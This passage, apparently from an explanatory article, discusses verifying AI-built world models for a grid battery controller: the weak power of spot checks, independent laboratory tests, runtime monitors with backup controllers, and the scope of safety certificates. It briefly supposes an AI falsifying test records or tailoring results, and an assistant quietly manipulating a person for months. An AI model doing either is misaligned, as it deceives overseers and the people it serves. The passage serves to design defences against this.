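Spot checks give limited protection. If 10 of 10,000 test records are false and assessors check 300 at random, they have only a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. To reach 95 per cent, they would have to check about 2,600. Keeping some evidence out of the AI's reach is more effective. An independent laboratory could choose the test conditions after the developers have submitted the final model, take the measurements with its own instruments and compare them with the model's predictions. The AI could then still write the model without being able to tailor the test results to fit it.

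### Monitoring and the wider safety case

Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors to check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and to switch to a backup system if they do not. The critic who attended the workshop calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That objection overlooks that the proof depends on the model's assumptions. On the grid, a monitor could detect that the frequency was falling by 0.17 hertz per second when the model predicted 0.125, and activate a simpler controller with larger reserves.

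Monitoring can also correct the safety analysis. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating a world model's prediction errors from incoming observations and using those estimates to adjust the assessment of which states are safe. Both methods work only if an error becomes visible while there is still time to act. Grid operators measure frequency many times a second, but an assistant may manipulate someone for months without producing any clear signal.

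The grades would therefore support only one part of a safety case. The rest would include the proof, the monitor, tests of the backup and limits on what the AI can do. A certificate for the battery controller might cover one grid, a fixed set of actions and a stated range of stored energy. It would lapse if the operator connected a major new power line or the developers retrained the network.
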